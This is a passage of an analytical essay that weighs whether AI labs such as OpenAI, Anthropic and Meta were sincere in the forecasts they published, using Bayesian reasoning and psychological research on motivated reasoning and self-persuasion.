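In two cases, later events provided a fairly good version of the missing comparison. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after nine months, and its nonprofit stayed in control under pressure from two attorneys general while the company raised its largest funding round. The forecast failed both times. Two results can't show how the other claims would have turned out, but they are a reason not to accept a claim just because nobody can test it.

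When a lab was right about the direction of events, it was often wrong about the timing or the size. The harms OpenAI listed in 2019 occurred, but years later and mostly with other models. OpenAI was also right that year that AGI would be expensive, but it badly underestimated the cost. It was right that society would have a low-stakes period in which to adapt, but that period ended before the main rules were in place.

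The labs also did better at extending technical trends than at predicting other people. OpenAI correctly expected machine-written text to become harder to detect, and Clark correctly expected language models to be able to write propaganda within two years. The labs did worse at predicting what criminals would bother to do, what their critics would come to believe, which models developers would pick and what evidence would persuade governments. But Meta was wrong about its own technology, and Anthropic correctly expected other companies to copy its safety framework.

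Labs helped bring about several of the nine successes, so those are weak evidence of foresight. OpenAI kept its own promise to open-source more, and Anthropic kept its promise to publish Risk Reports. OpenAI also forecast that converting would bring in money, and it helped confirm this by agreeing to let SoftBank make much of its investment conditional on the conversion. Karnofsky's forecast that no frontier lab would slow down significantly because of a safety policy covers his own employer, whose policy he had just rewritten to make a pause less likely.

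Other claims were harder to prove wrong because they used vague phrases, such as Sutskever's "at some point" and the OpenAI board's "structural bespokeness". If the board's phrase did not refer to the nonprofit's control, the number of failures drops from eight to seven.

### How the cases were chosen

Cases qualified only if the lab had published a reason that outsiders could at least partly check, so the six are not a random sample. Four concern OpenAI alone, a fifth concerns OpenAI and Meta, and none concerns Google DeepMind or xAI. Eight failures in 35 rows therefore isn't an estimate of how often AI labs are wrong. The count also depends on how finely the scorer divides each reason, since splitting one failed claim in two would add a failure.

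This way of choosing cases probably makes the labs look worse in some respects. Famous reversals attract critics, who collect evidence of failure, and specific claims are easier to refute than vague ones. A lab that changes its policy without explanation doesn't appear in the table, so the method penalizes companies for being candid. But the labs choose which reasons to publish, which makes the record look better than their private reasoning.

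### How far a failed forecast should change anyone's mind

For the moment, call a lab sincere if it made its decision because it believed the forecast. Call the reason a rationalization if the lab decided on other grounds, such as money, and adopted the forecast to justify the decision. Bayes' rule describes how evidence changes the odds between the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

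The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI labs, so all the probabilities in the calculations below are illustrative.

Suppose a forecast fails with probability 0.5 if it is a rationalization and 0.4 if it is sincere. The two numbers are close because honest experts are often wrong, as Tetlock found, and because someone looking for an excuse will usually pick a plausible one. The outcome is therefore only weak evidence about sincerity. If the forecast fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, and a reader who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would raise the probability of rationalization from 50 percent to about 56 percent. If it comes true, the ratio is 0.5/0.6, and the same reader would lower the probability to about 45 percent.

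The direction of the errors can matter much more. Suppose an error favors the lab with probability 0.8 if the lab is rationalizing and 0.5 if it is sincere. One error in the lab's favor then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for rationalizing. Five independent ones have a combined ratio of 1.6⁵, or about 10 to 1, which would raise a reader's probability that the lab is rationalizing from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

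Anyone who accuses a lab of insincerity also has to count the errors that did not help it. With the same numbers, each of those errors has a ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which favors sincerity. OpenAI has six clear failures among the scorecards, not counting the test of its conduct on chips. Three of them helped OpenAI: the forecasts that everyone would turn against open-sourcing, that American open models would win users abroad, and that investors would not accept nonprofit control. It is hard to say whether the other three did. They are the warning about GPT-2 and two forecasts from 2019, that about $10 billion would be enough and that OpenAI could wait until after AGI to make money.

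The result depends almost entirely on how the scorer classifies the three old, unclear errors. It is about 4 to 1 in favor of rationalization if the scorer leaves them out, and about 4 to 1 in favor of sincerity if the scorer counts them as errors that did not help OpenAI.

The 10 to 1 figure also assumes that the errors are independent, and they often aren't. Three of the six cases draw on Altman's February 2023 statement. An author who is too optimistic about one thing is likely to be too optimistic about others, so several errors in one document may come from a single mistaken outlook.

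For example, suppose half of all sincere authors are optimists, whose errors favor the lab 80 percent of the time, and half are pessimists, whose errors favor it 20 percent of the time. A sincere error still favors the lab half the time on average. But the probability that all five of an author's errors favor the lab is 0.33 for an optimist and almost zero for a pessimist, or 0.16 for a sincere author picked at random. It is also 0.33 for a rationalizer, so the ratio is 2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. More errors in the lab's favor by the same author would hardly raise the ratio, because they can't distinguish a sincere optimist from a rationalizer.

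The 0.5 for a sincere lab is probably too low, because labs give reasons only for what they decide to do. A sincere lab that overestimates the benefits of releasing a model will release it and publish the overestimate. If it underestimates them, it may do nothing and publish nothing. So its published errors will tend to favor its decisions, and also its business when those decisions earn money. If a sincere lab's errors favor it 70 percent of the time, even five independent errors give a ratio of only about 2 to 1.

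### Better evidence than accuracy

Evidence that a lab gave up money to act on its forecast can outweigh several wrong predictions. Suppose a sincere lab would accept a serious financial cost to act on its forecast with probability 0.6, and a rationalizing lab would do so with probability 0.2. One such act then favors sincerity by a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. About five independent failed forecasts would cancel it if each favored rationalization by 1.25 to 1.

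Whether a lab could have foreseen a failure is also more informative than the failure itself. An error that anyone would have made isn't a sign of bad faith, but a lab that ignored what it already knew was either careless or not really relying on the forecast. OpenAI does fairly well by this standard for GPT-2. It had tested only one of the four harms it named, synthetic news, but it said at the time that it wasn't sure the decision was right. Sutskever does worse, because researchers were already divided over openness when he predicted that everyone would agree. Altman knew of at least one serious objection to his 2023 statement, since Soares had commented on a draft. For its prediction about early release, OpenAI could have looked at how slowly governments had regulated earlier technologies.

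In the restructuring case, OpenAI's board knew that Microsoft had invested billions under a capped return and nonprofit control. But it also knew what other investors were demanding in private, which outsiders still don't know. A lab can therefore look more careless from the public record than it was.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest example of a problem that someone foresaw. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic then, but he worked with METR on the idea behind such policies. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he already thought it unachievable to protect model weights from state-backed hackers if very powerful AI came soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he expected companies to push back on anything they couldn't do and thought it useful to start by agreeing on what was desirable. He did not expect people to treat the policies as hard promises, and says he would otherwise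 have pushed for a far less ambitious design. His account shows that one of the idea's designers saw the difficulty, but not that Anthropic's leaders did.

Critics should meet the same standard as labs. After Anthropic dropped its promise, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never believed in the policy and asked readers to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A commenter on a copy of thezvi's post, which quotes Yudkowsky, asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. The question is fair because a prediction that nobody can find deserves no more credit than a lab's vague one.

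Hubinger's position is easier to check. He had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would at some point force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. thezvi reported that the market stood near zero by April 2026. Hubinger was probably wrong, but he had made a forecast that could embarrass him, and people seldom do that for a claim they know is false. In the same post, thezvi promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period despite serious harm to itself.

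#### Acting on the forecast

OpenAI withheld a finished GPT-2 for nine months, which is good evidence that at least some of its leaders believed the warning. Its worst-case test of gpt-oss is also consistent with a real concern about open weights. The worst mismatch is between OpenAI's chip plans and its warning about a compute overhang. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open is also hard to reconcile with its earlier caution. OpenAI said it released models early to give governments time to regulate, but it opposed some of the regulation. Its conduct after its restructuring is weak evidence of what it believed, because officials had pressed it to keep the nonprofit in control.

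Anthropic's case has changed over the year. In the spring, Williams and Freund argued that if the problem is that no lab can safely stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind every lab. They thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for, though they recognized that the politics were difficult. In June Anthropic called for developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*, 2026). In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also said Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators who get access like an employee's, a step it had committed to take regardless of what other labs did. Giving outsiders this access is better evidence of sincerity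 than proposing a law, which demands little of Anthropic if Congress is unlikely to pass it.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission, and that its record validates its strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. A fair test would have to include the times Anthropic chose revenue over its mission, and Amodei, as its chief executive, is unlikely to list many of them.

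Even when a company makes a sacrifice, its conduct may fit several motives. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) compares an openly domineering argument for building powerful AI first with a reluctant one that presents it as the least bad choice. Both lead a company to build as fast as it can. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) tries to infer Anthropic's aims from its actions. In CA23's account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and then plans to pause and use its lead for safety research. But a company that only wanted to win would race too. The difference would appear when the time came to pause, and CA23 doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead.

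#### Changing course

A lab that believed its forecast should respond when the forecast fails. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 when it admitted that the threat was less immediate than it had thought and released the model. Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, and the company released open weights later that year. But OpenAI continued with Stargate after Altman came to think a fast takeoff was more likely. The restructuring looks worse, because OpenAI cited the need for capital both when it planned to end the nonprofit's control and when it decided to keep that control. OpenAI's defenders can say that the need for capital was only a reason for issuing ordinary shares, which both plans included, but that leaves the plan to end the nonprofit's control unexplained.

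Anthropic gave the fullest account of its own failures, but outsiders could already see most of them, such as slow government action. Only insiders could confirm the first success it listed, that the policy had pushed staff to build stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's admissions, such as the pressure he felt to judge models below the thresholds, are better evidence of sincerity because outsiders could not have known about them. He also worried that focusing on preventing the theft of model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect less exciting security work.

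Most of these changes were convenient for the lab that made them. Releasing GPT-2 ended an unpopular restriction, and dropping the pause promise removed a threat to Anthropic's business. A lab that was rationalizing would gladly have made both changes. OpenAI's costly slowdown in August 2026 is an exception.

### Believing a convenient reason

A lab's leaders can rationalize a decision and still be sincere. They can make the decision for the money, find a respectable reason afterwards, and then believe that reason completely. Psychologists call the underlying process motivated reasoning, in which people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach.

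In an influential review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. The bias enters when they search their memories. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more past successes than failures. People don't notice that they have looked at only part of what they know, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity". If Kunda is right, motivated people should usually give respectable reasons, so a rationalized forecast may fail only slightly more often than an honest one.

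It is hard to show that a motive causes a belief, because people usually choose to defend what they already think. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely certain relevant facts were to be true, which side would win the same debate in other rooms, and how to divide some money between charities, one of which supported a side of the motion. On the first two questions, a debater's chance of winning a cash prize was one minus their Brier score, which rewarded honest answers.

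Within those 15 minutes, debaters had moved toward the side they had drawn. They were more likely to believe facts that helped their case, and more confident that their side would win elsewhere. The effect on each of these two beliefs was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect on charitable giving was weak. Overall, the effects were only about 21 percent as large as the average in laboratory studies. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not noticeably reduce them. A prize of 50 euros instead of 5 did not reduce the bias about facts either. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as biased about which side would win.

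If 15 minutes on a side assigned by coin toss can shift a skilled debater's beliefs a little, then years of defending an employer's strategy, with a fortune in shares depending on it, could plausibly shift an employee's beliefs more. But nobody has run that experiment. People who work at AI labs also differ from the debaters in that they chose their side, many presumably because they already agreed with it.

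Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side also got higher scores from the judges. This fits the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs of a conscious liar. The theory is disputed. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and he and others question whether such biases are really self-deception. If the theory is right, an executive's obvious conviction is poor evidence that the stated reason came before the decision.

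### Should anyone read motives from this record?

The best argument against judging sincerity from the scores is that people's beliefs and desires usually support the same conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) calls this problem "observational equivalence". When people accept a convenient claim too easily, they may want it to be true, or it may simply fit what they already believed. Altman could have argued for building AGI soon because it suited OpenAI, or he could have founded OpenAI because he already thought building AGI was a good idea. Either way, he would have made the same statement in 2023, and probably the same errors.

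Researchers can partly separate the effects of beliefs and wishes in an experiment. Hutmacher and colleagues describe one in which Celniker and Ditto asked people what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then had them judge the methods of an invented study. Some people knew the study's results and others did not. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in the judgments. Outsiders can't run a similar experiment on an AI lab's past decisions, and even in this one, people's wishes may have shaped their earlier beliefs.

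A lab may not have a single motive. Ten named people reviewed Altman's 2023 statement, for example. According to Habryka, some Anthropic employees treated the scaling policy as binding, while Karnofsky always thought of it as a first version that the company would revise. Both could be honest. Because they disagreed, whether Anthropic believed in its promise may depend on which of them had the power to decide.

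But people have to decide whether to trust labs without waiting for proof. Motivated reasoning is common, it can happen in minutes, and the people who do it don't notice. AI companies are unlikely to be an exception with so much money at stake, and Karnofsky describes pressure inside Anthropic that he felt himself. The strongest evidence in the record comes from two specific cases rather than a count of errors. OpenAI gave the same reason for two opposite decisions about its nonprofit, and it financed more chips after warning about a surplus of them. Beliefs formed honestly in advance explain these choices less well than they explain an ordinary wrong prediction.

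That evidence justifies giving less weight to a lab's forecast when the lab benefits from it, but it doesn't justify calling anyone a liar. A bank likewise checks a borrower's own estimate of what a house is worth without needing to know whether the borrower is dishonest or just attached to the house.

Labs could make their motives easier to judge by committing themselves earlier. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people judging a simulated murder trial were less swayed by the order of the evidence if they were told, before seeing it, that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterward did not help. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He could make that testable by naming, in advance, the results that would change his mind and the people outside the company who would decide whether those results had occurred.
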